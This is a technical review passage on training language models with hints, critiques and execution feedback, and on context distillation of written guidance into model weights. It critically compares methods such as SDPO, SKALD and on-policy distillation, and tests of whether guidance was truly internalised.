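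None of these comparisons gives the methods equal training time. With 2.3 times the computation, GRPO could make about 18 attempts at each problem instead of eight. On a problem with a 1% chance of success, there would still be about an 83% chance that every attempt failed, so the extra attempts probably wouldn't help much with the hardest problems. But they might improve the average score as much as hints do. SAGE-LIGHT comes closest to matching GRPO's training time, because it chooses the strength of a hint from the learner's success rate on its previous pass through the problems instead of trying several strengths. It took 20% more time than GRPO on Qwen2.5 and gained 0.8 points there, 1.1 on Llama and 0.2 on Qwen3.

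The results for LUFFY and Scaf-GRPO also partly check these earlier methods, and they show that help from a stronger model doesn't always produce a better learner. LUFFY replaces one of the learner's answers with a full solution from DeepSeek-R1. When Liao and colleagues reran it, it made Llama and Qwen3 worse than they were before training and slightly improved on GRPO only with Qwen2.5. Scaf-GRPO, which uses hints from a stronger model, did not beat GRPO on average with any of the three models. Xia and colleagues write that Scaf-GRPO improves on GRPO, but the figures they reprint show it slightly behind. The reruns aren't exact replications, because researchers with a competing method ran the original code with new problems and models.

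### Fading the hints

A model that gets a hint on every training problem can come to depend on hints. Fan, Li and colleagues observed this in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (2026) while training Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems in several languages. In a pilot study, they used QUESTA, an earlier method that adds part of a worked solution to every training problem. The model earned more reward in training than one trained with ordinary GRPO, but did worse when tested without hints. Its answers also became longer and more repetitive.

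This result contradicts the simple argument from mixed groups. The hints raised the reward during training, but the learner did worse than it would have if trained without them. Success with a hint is therefore not evidence of learning, and researchers need to test the learner without the hint.

Fan and colleagues' own method, LANG, reduces the hints gradually. At step t, the learner sees this share of the worked solution:

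½ × (1 + cos(πt/T))

where T is the step at which hints stop. If T is 100, the learner sees the whole solution at the start, 85% of it at step 25, half at step 50 and 15% at step 75. This takes away little at first and most in the middle. In their tests it did better than removing the same amount at each step or removing most of the solution early.

LANG also keeps giving hints for longer in languages where the learner still struggles, such as those with little training text. It sorts languages into three groups by how much text is available in them, and tracks the share of problems in each group on which the learner produces at least one above-average answer. Once a smoothed version of this share passes a threshold, LANG stops giving hints for that group.

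The main score counts an answer only if it is correct and entirely in the language of the question. LANG scored 28.6% on a test in ten languages and 15.6% on another in eighteen, compared with 26.3% and 13.9% for GRPO with an added reward for using the right language. These gains are modest, and LANG also includes a short round of supervised training beforehand. Without that training, its average fell by 3.0%. A version that kept full hints throughout is a better test of fading the hints, and it also did worse than LANG.

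DeepSeek-R1 supplied the worked solutions for the hints. When Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead, the improvement over the untrained model was almost the same as with DeepSeek-R1 on both tests, so the choice of model for the solutions seems to have mattered less than when the hints stopped.

SAGE has a similar effect without a timetable, because the learner gets a hint only after it fails, and it needed fewer hints as training went on. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparable approach for a model with about a trillion parameters, which gets hints "when needed" on difficult tasks with sparse rewards. This shows that developers have used hints on models much larger than the small ones in the experiments above, but it doesn't show how much the hints helped.

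### A model that has read the feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) replace hints with language feedback, which they use to identify the errors in a failed answer. In their method, SDPO, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student answers the problem, and the teacher has feedback on that answer added to its prompt. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, as in context distillation, except that the added text changes with each attempt.

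In one example, the problem is to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a range that ends at n + 1, which in the programming language Python includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one and calculates how probable each token is now that the feedback is in the prompt. Each token then gets its own advantage:

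A = log [ P(token | problem, feedback, answer so far) / P(token | problem, answer so far) ]

Suppose the student gave the "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.1. The advantage is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so training makes that token less likely. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have an advantage close to zero. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage, including the ones that were right. If every answer in the group had failed, the model would learn nothing from GRPO, but with SDPO it would still learn to change the end of the range.

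The main experiment used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest questions. The feedback came from a program that ran the code and reported errors or failed tests. If another answer in the group had succeeded, the teacher also received that answer. Training with SDPO raised accuracy without feedback from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many answers. Each step took only slightly longer, because checking an answer again is much faster than writing one.

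Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same 131 problems, using half of each problem's tests in training and all of them for the final score. This allows a fair comparison between SDPO and GRPO, but it measures how well the model learned those problems rather than how well it would solve new ones. The paper also compares the model's 48.8% with the 40.5% of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, which isn't fair because Claude Sonnet 4 had not been trained on those problems.

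The error messages explain only part of the gain. After 60 training steps, the student reached 39.9% when the teacher saw only the error messages, 42.6% when it saw only the model's own successful answers, and 48.3% when it saw both. A successful answer shows one way to fix the mistake that an error message identifies. Adding the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the result to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to stick to the original approach.

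SDPO also depends on how well the model uses feedback. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. A small model may not be able to interpret an error message well enough to correct its answer, so its teacher provides little useful training signal.

### SDPO at equal training time

In another set of experiments, Hübotter and colleagues ran SDPO and GRPO for five hours each on the same hardware. The tasks had separate training and test questions but no written feedback. The teacher saw only a successful answer from the same group, if there was one. The table shows the best accuracy each method reached, with the better of two versions used for GRPO.

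| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 57.5% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Using software tools | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

SDPO won seven of the ten comparisons, with an average lead of 3.2 points that falls to 0.4 without chemistry. In chemistry, Olmo3 needed only 50 minutes with SDPO to match five hours of GRPO. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long on average, which makes the finished model cheaper to run.

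These tasks had no written feedback, so the table is evidence for scoring each token separately rather than for learning from comments. In the programming experiment, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages over each answer, so that every token in it got the same one. SDPO then kept only part of its lead over GRPO, which suggests that the feedback and the finer scoring both helped.

### Learning before the first success

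The strongest case for written feedback comes from problems the model has never solved. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine programming problems, each so hard that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving it in 64 attempts. GRPO can't start learning from such a problem until the model happens to solve it, but SDPO can learn from the error message that each failed attempt produces.

The researchers let the model practise on one problem at a time and recorded how often it found a solution within 2,750 attempts. With SDPO it did so in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated attempts without learning. When the model kept the feedback from earlier attempts in its prompt instead of training on it, the figure was 35.6%. The prompt could hold the feedback from about 1,000 attempts, after which the program discarded the oldest.

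On one problem, only SDPO succeeded, after 321 attempts. For most problems in this part of the study, the teacher couldn't produce a right answer when it first saw the feedback, so the model can't simply have copied the teacher's solution and had to improve through a series of partial corrections. But the sample is small, and Hübotter and colleagues left out problems that no method solved, so the 53.2% success rate doesn't apply to very hard problems in general.

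### Critiques from a larger model

A program can report that a test failed but can't explain what is wrong with an argument. Song and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, to write critiques of answers by Llama-3.1-8B. During training, the smaller model answered a problem, received a critique and tried again. During testing, it had one attempt and received no critique.

Song and colleagues propose two ways to turn the critiques into better first attempts. The first, self distillation, treats the second answer as an example of what the learner should have written the first time. The second answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. This avoids GRPO's problem with groups in which every answer is right. Suppose one first answer in eight is right and the critiques lead to eight right second answers. Their advantage would be zero if they were compared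 with each other, but it is 0.875 because they are compared with the first answers. The learner therefore keeps learning from them until it succeeds without the critique.

The second method, feedback modelling, trains the learner to predict the critique as well as solve the problem. This is the approach their theory supports when rewards are rare.

The table shows accuracy on a first attempt without critiques. "GRPO with critiques" means ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, with the critique included in the prompt for the second attempt. The first three tasks are puzzles, and the learner trained on the same kinds of puzzle. For the last two tasks, it trained on a separate collection of competition problems.

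| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with critiques | Self distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

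The gains on puzzles are far larger than any from hints. On the mathematics tests, the gains are 2 to 4 points, about the same as for SAGE and HiLL. Song and colleagues suggest that feedback speeds up learning most when the test resembles the training problems. In Knights and Knaves, for example, where the player must work out who is lying, a critique of one puzzle may contain a method that solves most of the others. The learner's stories also improved, from 6.8 out of 10 with GRPO to 8.8 with self distillation, but a language model graded them.

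The third results column is another test of transfer. Reading critiques and revising its answers improved the learner's second attempts, but in most cases its first attempts were no better than with ordinary GRPO. The exception was Binary Matrix, where they were almost perfect. Practice with feedback can therefore improve first attempts without any special method, but Song and colleagues' results suggest that it usually doesn't. This column is also the fairest baseline for their methods, because its learner also wrote two answers and received critiques.

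To test whether the critiques' content mattered, Song and colleagues replaced them with a sentence that indicated only whether the learner's answer was right. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. This control is better than most in the literature on advice, because the learner still had a second attempt and was told whether the first had failed.

Self-distillation resembles the version of SAGE that failed, since both train the learner to produce, without help, an answer it wrote with help. Song and colleagues report that the usual statistical correction for the difference between answering with and without help made training unstable, and that self-distillation worked best without it. They also combined self-distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning and compared second answers with first ones, which SAGE did not do. The tasks were different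 too, so the two studies don't show which of these differences explains why self-distillation worked and that version of SAGE failed.

Song and colleagues present critiques as less work to produce than full solutions, which would be true for a person who can spot a mistake faster than they can solve the problem. In their experiment, however, the critic has almost 30 times as many parameters as the learner and could have written solutions itself. The main comparison doesn't include a learner trained to imitate solutions from the larger model, so it doesn't establish that critiques were the better use of that model.

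## Tests of whether written guidance has moved into the weights

Most of the hints and critiques in the previous section applied to a single problem or attempt. A company's rules, a debugging procedure or notes on how to win a game apply to many tasks, and a language model can follow them from its prompt without any training. Researchers have also tried to train such texts into a model's weights, so that the model follows them without seeing them in the prompt. Models tested without the text usually do better after this training than before it. But researchers found in 2026 that much of the improvement can appear even when the training text is irrelevant or missing, so a better score alone is weak evidence that the model has learned what the text says.

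### Guidance left in the prompt

Developers usually leave an agent's guidance as text. They put it in a system prompt that precedes every conversation, an instruction file stored with a project's code, or a skill, which is a package of instructions, scripts and other files that the agent loads when needed.

Text in the prompt often helps a great deal. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested untrained models with and without guidance in 14 combinations of model and task. The guidance improved performance in 13 of them and made no difference in the other. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, one model's success rate rose from 5.5% to 43.0%. On medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 60.0% to 73.2%, but Qwen3-8B improved only from 71.2% to 71.4%. Extra text can also do harm. In a separate test on classifying chemical reactions, the untrained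 model's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 74.0% when a program added relevant information, such as similar examples, to each question.

The quality of the text matters too. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B write notes on its own attempts at Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. Three randomly chosen sets of notes raised its success rate from 6.3% to 20.2% on average, and the best set from a pool of 300 raised it to 31.4%. Choosing good notes helped almost as much as having notes at all. Because the model wrote the notes itself, the result isn't evidence about instructions written by people. Notes also don't suit every model. When Ye and colleagues put a larger model's notes into a smaller model's prompt, the smaller model did worse.

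Prompts take memory and time because the model has to process their text each time it uses them. Ye and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens of notes for games and 16,384 for mathematics. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) used a much longer text of 128,000 tokens. They found that a small model needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to answer a question about the text, but less than 50 megabytes when the same information was in its weights.

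An agent also has to load a skill to benefit from it. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) searched about 3.35 million records of agents at work and found that only 3.2% contained a successfully loaded skill followed by further action. Agents succeeded more often in these records than in the others, but the tasks may have differed, and many tasks in the other records may not have needed a skill.

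### How context distillation works

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a text as it does with the text in its prompt. In the basic version that Charakorn and colleagues describe, one model plays both teacher and student:

1. The teacher receives the guidance c and a question x, and writes an answer y.
2. The student, which starts as an exact copy, receives only the question. It calculates how probable each token of the teacher's answer is.
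3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The process repeats with many different questions about the same guidance. With only one question, the student could simply memorise the answer.

Formally, training minimises the average over questions of

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θc(y | x) )

where θ stands for the teacher's weights and θc for the student's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single choice between options i, with probabilities P(i) and Q(i), it is

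KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log [ P(i) / Q(i) ]

and equals zero only if P and Q are the same.

Suppose the guidance is "yellow squares kill", and a player can go straight ahead onto a yellow square or take a detour. The teacher is given the warning and assigns going ahead a probability of 0.02. The student is not given it and assigns both moves 0.5. The divergence is 0.02 × log(0.02/0.5) + 0.98 × log(0.98/0.5), or about 0.60. Once training has lowered the student's probability of going ahead to 0.1, the divergence is about 0.05.

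Charakorn and colleagues call internalisation successful if the model can access a text's information through its weights and behaves as if the text were in its prompt. A student that avoids yellow squares in the training levels meets this standard only if it also avoids them in new levels and can answer questions about them as the teacher would.

### Training on the student's own answers

In the basic method, the student practises only on answers written by the teacher, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including mistakes the teacher wouldn't have made. In the yellow-square game, a student that only watched a well-warned player might never learn what to do after straying into a corner surrounded by yellow.

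In on-policy context distillation, Ye and colleagues' method, the student therefore writes the answers. It answers each question without the guidance. As in Hübotter and colleagues' SDPO, the teacher then calculates its own probabilities for every token of that answer, with the added text in its prompt. The loss is

L = average over tokens of KL( student without c ‖ teacher with c )

and training adjusts the student to reduce it. By default the teacher's weights stay fixed.

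The order of the two distributions is now reversed, so the largest penalties fall on tokens that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher. In the example above, the initial divergence becomes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.02) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.98), or about 1.27, because the student makes a move half the time that has a probability of only 0.02 under the teacher.

The table shows some of Ye and colleagues' results, as percentages. The guidance was the best set of the model's own notes in the first three rows and an optimised system prompt in the last two.

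| Task and model | Untrained, no text | Untrained, text in prompt | Basic distillation, no text | On-policy distillation, no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Spotting harmful content, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

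Both kinds of distillation clearly improved the models, but the on-policy version's lead in the two games was only three or four of the 128 test games.

The trained students also did better without the text than the untrained models did with it. If training had only moved the text into the weights, the students should have done no better than the untrained models with the text in the prompt. They must therefore have learned something else, perhaps how to answer this type of question or what form the answer should take. The last row also shows how much depends on the starting point. On the same harmful-content data, Wang and colleagues measured 60.8% for untrained Llama-3.2-3B without the text, twice Ye and colleagues' figure.

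On-policy distillation can also fail to teach something the student never produces. Hao, Yang and colleagues selected mathematics problems that a model had failed to solve in 128 attempts (*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, 2026). A teacher with guidance did much better on them. Basic distillation passed on a substantial part of this improvement to the student, while on-policy distillation passed on very little.

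To find out why, Hao and colleagues taught a model invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour", with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. The model learned answers of every length quickly with basic distillation, but with on-policy distillation it began to learn the shortest answers first and the longest last. The teacher can show the student the fifth token of an answer only after the student has written the first four, so the student has to learn a long answer piece by piece from the beginning. There were only eight facts of each length, but the order of learning fits this explanation well.

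Hao and colleagues' own method lets the teacher rewrite only the part of an answer that went wrong. It raised Qwen3-8B's average on eight mathematics tests to 48.0%, compared with 42.4% for on-policy distillation. For every method, they reported the checkpoint that scored best on these same tests, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

### Removing the text

The most obvious test is to remove the guidance from the prompt and see whether the model still does better than before training. Any improvement that remains can't come from the model reading the guidance as it answers.

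The removal test is close to conclusive when the text contains an arbitrary fact. Charakorn and colleagues hid a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in a long document. Their system reads the document once and produces a small set of changes to a model's weights. The changed model gave the right number almost every time without seeing the document, even when the document had about 40,000 tokens, five times what the model's prompt can hold. A guess would be right once in 10,000 attempts, so the information must have reached the model through its weights.

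General advice is harder to test, because a model can get better at mathematics or debugging in many ways. In *Distill Skills into Weights, Not Prompts*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a method called SKALD to train models to solve mathematics problems. SKALD combines ordinary reinforcement learning by GRPO with on-policy distillation. The student sees only the problem, while the teacher also sees a card that describes a principle, when to use it and which mistakes to avoid. A larger model wrote the cards from worked solutions, and the median card was relevant to about five training problems.

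The table shows the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 872 test problems. Every version was tested without a card.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 45.52 | – |
| GRPO with a card in the model's prompt, later withdrawn | 46.60 | 1.08 |
| SKALD, teacher without a card | 48.01 | 2.49 |
| SKALD, teacher with a shuffled card | 48.83 | 3.31 |
| SKALD, teacher with the matching card | 50.37 | 4.85 |

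The full method passes the removal test, with an improvement of nearly 5 points. But half of that improvement remained when the teacher had no card, and about two thirds remained when the cards were shuffled. Giving the teacher the right card instead of a shuffled one added only 1.5 points. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to any card may explain part of the gain, and that claims of complete assimilation would need more direct tests.

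It may seem strange that a student can learn from a teacher with the same weights and no extra information. SKALD's loss function offers a possible explanation. For each token, training moves the student towards a target proportional to

q × p^τ

where q is the teacher's probability, p the student's, and τ a setting that starts at 0.8 and falls to zero. If the teacher and the student have the same prompt, q equals p and the target is proportional to p^(1+τ). A student that favours one token over another by 60% to 40% then gets a target of about 67% to 33%. Training would make the model more confident in what it already prefers, whatever the cards contain.

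The remaining 1.5 points probably reflect the general method described in the cards. When Jiang and colleagues exchanged each card for another about the same kind of method, accuracy changed by only 0.11 points. The cards also weren't just revealing answers, since a model shown a card could recover the answer to 5.1% of problems, compared with 2.4% for the problem alone and 94.2% for the full solution.

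A similar doubt applies to Liu and colleagues' results. They took records in which an agent had loaded a skill and completed its task, deleted the skill's text and the agent's request for it, and trained models on the rest. They then had the models continue other tasks without any skill text. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, preferred the trained Qwen3-8B's work to the untrained model's in 82.8% of cases. The figure was 82.2% for tasks whose skills had not appeared in the training data. Liu and colleagues present this as transfer to new skills. The closeness of the two figures also means that most of the improvement probably came from general working habits, since knowing a skill's procedure should help most on tasks that need that skill.

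### Restoring the text

Wang and colleagues proposed a second test. If a model has fully learned a text, putting the text back in the prompt should change nothing. They trained students by on-policy distillation in their 14 combinations of model and task, then tested them with and without the original guidance. In eight combinations, the student performed worse with the guidance than without it.

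The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B on 500 medical questions. After training, it answered 74.8% correctly without the text and 65.3% with it. Adding the text made it miss about 59 of the roughly 374 questions it had answered correctly, and correct its answers to only about 11 others. Wang and colleagues define the harm rate as the share of correct answers that become wrong when the text is added. It was 15.7% here.

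Written guidance may affect the student twice if it is still in the prompt after training. The training loss compares the teacher only with the student without the text, so it does not control how the student answers with the text in its prompt, although both kinds of answer depend on the same weights. For example, a student that has learned caution from a warning could become too cautious when it reads the warning again.

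Performance fell in eight of 14 cases, but the falls ranged from 0.1 to 18.2 points, and three were about 1 point or less. Wang and colleagues also trained each student only once.

The harm rates for games and mathematics are also hard to interpret, because the models chose their moves and answers partly at random. In Frozen Lake, one student won 63.8% of games without the text and 52.6% with it, and its harm rate was 41.2%. If all games were equally hard and the text had no effect, a student that wins 63.8% of the time would still lose about 36% of the games it had won before when it replayed them. Running each student twice without the text would show how much of the harm is due to chance. The medical figures don't have this problem, because the models always chose the most probable token in those tests.

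In some other combinations, the guidance still helped after training. A student in Frozen Lake won 73.4% of games without the guidance and 86.5% with it, so the student evidently hadn't learned everything useful in it.

Wang and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a second term to the loss, which penalises the student if its answers with the text differ from its answers without it. This lowered the harm rate in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14. For Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, the rate fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. But the student that had still benefited from its guidance in Frozen Lake now won 70.1% of games with the text, down from 86.5%.

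A model can also pass the restoration test by ignoring the text. Before any training on the guidance, Qwen3-8B scored 71.2% on medical questions without it and 71.4% with it. The additional loss term makes passing even less informative, because it trains the student to give the same answers in both conditions. The test is useful only for a student whose score without the text has already improved.

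Failing the test doesn't prove that the guidance is missing from the weights, either. A student model may have learned a rule but respond badly to a prompt that wasn't in its training data. The bad response is still a practical problem for developers, because users and other programs may well put similar instructions back into the prompt.

### Replacing the text with "be brief"

A third test keeps the training method the same but gives the teacher a text without any knowledge of the task. Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics by on-policy distillation. In one version, the teacher saw the correct solution to each problem. In three others, it saw a general instruction:

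- "Brief" told it to cut unnecessary reasoning and answer as quickly as possible.
- "Decisive" told it to commit to one approach and not start again.
- "Critical" told it to question every step and consider alternatives.

On three sets of competition problems, "Brief" raised the student's average accuracy by 17.5 percentage points, "Decisive" by 16.9, correct solutions by 10.6, and "Critical" by 1.7. Students also improved substantially when Hao and colleagues gave their teachers solutions to other problems or incorrect solutions to the right problem.

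This experiment shows that a model can gain more than 10 points from an instruction to hurry up. A 10-point improvement after training with correct solutions therefore does not by itself show that the model learned any mathematics from them.

Hao and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from a reduction in entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a choice at 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33. "Brief" and "Decisive" made the teacher much more certain, and the student learned to be more certain too. This resembles the possible explanation for SKALD's gain without cards. Reduced entropy can't explain the whole effect, since correct solutions hardly reduced the teacher's entropy but still led to a sizeable gain.

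In one sense, the students did internalise the instruction, because they had learned to reason more decisively without anyone telling them to. But they hadn't gained knowledge of the problems. The test therefore distinguishes text that changes a model's manner from text that teaches it something about the task, and developers may want either.

A text that does no better than "Brief" gives no reason to believe that its content reached the weights. Doing better doesn't prove that it did, because a real guidance text also differs from a short instruction in length, format and vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues' shuffled cards are a stricter control, since they look exactly like the real ones. A poor result doesn't prove that the content was lost, because a student could learn several useful facts from a text and still gain fewer points from them than it would from adopting a more decisive style.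 To detect those facts, researchers need questions that nobody could answer without them, as in the tests with magic numbers and invented coaches.

### When stored guidance conflicts with the evidence

A learner should set advice aside when it sees that the advice doesn't apply, but this may be harder for a model once the guidance is in its weights. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prior-as-Skill*, using models that read both pictures and text.

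One test used nine invented procedures, each with 32 steps in a usual order, and showed each step as a picture of a word card. A model saw a series of pictures and had to say which of two steps came first. Some questions left out most or all of the pictures, so the model needed to know the usual order. In others, the pictures showed the two steps in reverse, and the correct answer was the order shown.

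Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B in several ways, with a teacher that had the usual order in writing. When the student saw all the pictures during training, it correctly answered 98.3% of the conflict questions, where the pictures contradict the usual order. But it could read the order from the pictures, so it didn't need to remember it, and with pictures missing it scored 51.1%, about the same as guessing. Training the student to reproduce the usual order itself raised its score with missing pictures to 69.1% but lowered its score on conflict questions to 83.8%. Students trained with only some of the pictures scored in between, and those that remembered more of the order made more mistakes on conflict questions.

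Testing the models without pictures gives a rough measure of how much they had stored. The first student had no overall preference for the usual order. The student trained on the order itself gave it an average probability of about 71%. This preference helps when there are no pictures, but the student also applied it when it had them. The usual order was correct in most of the training examples, so training did little to teach the student when to disregard it.

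Guidance in the prompt can cause the same mistake. When Lin and colleagues wrote the usual order into a model's prompt, it answered only 9.1% of conflict questions correctly. Because this model had no training on the task, its score isn't directly comparable with the students' scores. But the result does show that the mistake doesn't depend on moving guidance into the weights.

Lin and colleagues' solution is to keep the order of steps outside the model. Their program counts how often each step came before its neighbour in the training records. If step A came first in 8 out of 10, the program gives A a probability of coming first of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. For each question, the program prompts the model to check whether both steps are in the pictures. If they are, the model answers from the pictures. Otherwise, the program answers from the counts. This did better than every other method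 when pictures were missing and stayed close to the best students on conflict questions. It suits guidance that someone can reduce to a table of counts, which wouldn't be possible for most written advice.

A conflict test also needs to be paired with a test in which the evidence is missing. On its own, the conflict test favours a model that has learned nothing. The first student, for example, followed the pictures because it had no stored order to follow.

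### Keeping the instruction in the training input

In *AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), models trained with written skills in their input did better on a final test without the skills than models trained with the skills deleted. A large model first carried out tasks at a command line, in web searches and in software development, with the skills in its system prompt. Chen and colleagues then trained two smaller models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to imitate 512 records of this work for each kind of task. They kept the skills in the training input in one version and deleted them in the other, but the actions and reasoning to imitate were identical.

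The models trained with the skills in view did better in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.15 to 4.01 percentage points. Each difference is small. The command-line test has only 89 tasks and the software test 50, so a few points correspond to two or three tasks. But if keeping the skills in view made no difference and the results were independent, these models would do better in all six combinations only about once in 64 times.

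Chen and colleagues suggest that the skills help the student learn when an action applies. In one record, the teacher leaves a file's permissions unchanged because a rule in the skill says that changing them is unnecessary when another program runs the file. A student that sees the rule in its input can connect it to the decision, but a student that doesn't has to work out the condition from the record and may learn never to change permissions.

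This is consistent with the earlier finding that constant hints can make a model dependent on them. Those hints contained part of the solution to the problem, so the model could use them instead of working out that part itself. A skill gives a general rule, and the model still has to carry out the task.

Liu and colleagues, however, found that deleting the skills from the training records worked better. The judge preferred their trained Qwen3-8B to the untrained model in 82.8% of cases when they deleted the skills and in 58.9% when they kept them. This is probably because the agent in their records had asked for the skills itself, so training on the complete records taught the model to ask too. At the test, that model tried to load a skill in 44.5% of cases, although no skill text was available, compared with 2.6% for the model trained without the requests. Chen and colleagues' skills were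 in the system prompt from the start, so their students never learned to ask for them.

Deleting the requests also made the model less likely to ask for skills it still needed. Some skills contain private information or instructions for one system, which a model can't be expected to know. On 228 tasks that needed such a skill, untrained Qwen3-8B requested it half of the time. After training on records without requests, it did so in only 13.2% of cases and otherwise attempted the task without the skill. Liu and colleagues then added one complete record to the training data for every four with the skill deleted. This brought the rate back to 52.6%, but it also raised requests for skills the model was supposed to have internalised from 2.6% to 19.5% of cases.

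## Inspecting what an instructed model has learned

Removing, restoring or replacing a text tests a model by its behaviour. A researcher who has the model's weights can also look for the guidance inside the network. Suppose an agent that trained with the message "yellow squares kill" now avoids yellow squares without it. Three claims about this agent are easy to confuse:

- Someone can decode the fact from the network's activity with a probe.
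- The network uses the fact. The agent avoids the square because of that activity.
- Nothing else drives the behaviour. The agent has no other basis for avoiding the square, such as its size.

To support a claim about decoding, the probe has to work in new levels and outperform a similar classifier that sees only the screen. A claim about use needs an intervention, in which researchers change only the activity that represents danger and check whether the agent now steps onto yellow. To show that nothing else drives the behaviour, they must also remove the fact from the network, show that the agent then stops avoiding yellow, and rule out other explanations, for example by testing small yellow squares and large harmless ones.

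### Learners built to be readable

Some designs make inspection easier by keeping the knowledge in a form that people can read. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik (1994) turned an expert's rules into a neural network before training it. For the rule "a square is dangerous if it is yellow and moving", the program creates a unit for "dangerous", connects it to the units for "yellow" and "moving" with weights of 4, and subtracts 6 from the total. If both conditions hold, the unit receives 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which a standard S-shaped function turns into an output of 0.88. If only one holds, it receives −2 and its output is 0.12. The network therefore follows the rule before it is trained on any examples. It also has very weak connections to other inputs, so training can add conditions that the expert left out.

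After training, another program turns the network back into rules. It groups similar weights, replaces the weights in each group with their average, discards groups that don't affect the result, and writes what remains as "at least M of these N conditions". For example, if "large" had also acquired a weight of about 4, the new rule would be "dangerous if at least two of yellow, moving and large".

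Towell and Shavlik's best-known application was recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. The rules extracted from the trained network were nearly as accurate as the network itself. Because the rules can run without the network, comparing the two tests whether the readable part decides the behaviour. If both make the same decisions on new examples, the rules are a sufficient account of what the network does there; otherwise, the network has learned something that the rules omit.

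The labels in an extracted rule are less certain than the arithmetic, because the extraction method assumes that each unit keeps its meaning during training. If the "dangerous" unit has come to respond to anything near the edge of the screen, the extracted rule will still contain the word "dangerous".

In *Learning with Latent Language* (2018), Jacob Andreas, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine built a learner that must state its hypothesis in words. It first trains on many tasks that come with descriptions, and learns to apply a description to new cases. Given only a few examples of a new task, it proposes several descriptions, checks how well each accounts for the examples, and uses the best one to make its decisions.

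The new examples can affect those decisions only through the chosen sentence, so a researcher can read the sentence, replace it and observe the effect. Colas and colleagues' video-game model is also readable, because it plans with rules it wrote as a program. But in Andreas and colleagues' design, the neural network that interprets the sentence may not give the words their usual meanings. A network that has learned to treat "red" as "red or orange" could choose the sentence "red squares are safe" and then step onto an orange one. Researchers could check for this by having people apply the same sentence to new cases and comparing their decisions with the network's.

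### From instructions to activity and back

Most networks don't have a readable step, so researchers have to look in a network's internal activity for what it has learned. Reidar Riveland and Alexandre Pouget (2024), in *Natural Language Instructions Induce Compositional Generalization in Networks of Neurons*, studied this activity in networks that carry out simple laboratory tasks, such as responding to the stronger of two signals. A pretrained language model turns each written instruction into a list of numbers. A second network receives these numbers along with the signals and produces the response. The best version averaged 83% correct on tasks it had not practised and knew only from the instruction.

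The activity of the second network reflected how the tasks were related. For example, the difference in activity between responding towards a signal and responding away from it was similar across several pairs of tasks. This suggests that the network could follow new instructions because it could combine parts of tasks it had already learned.

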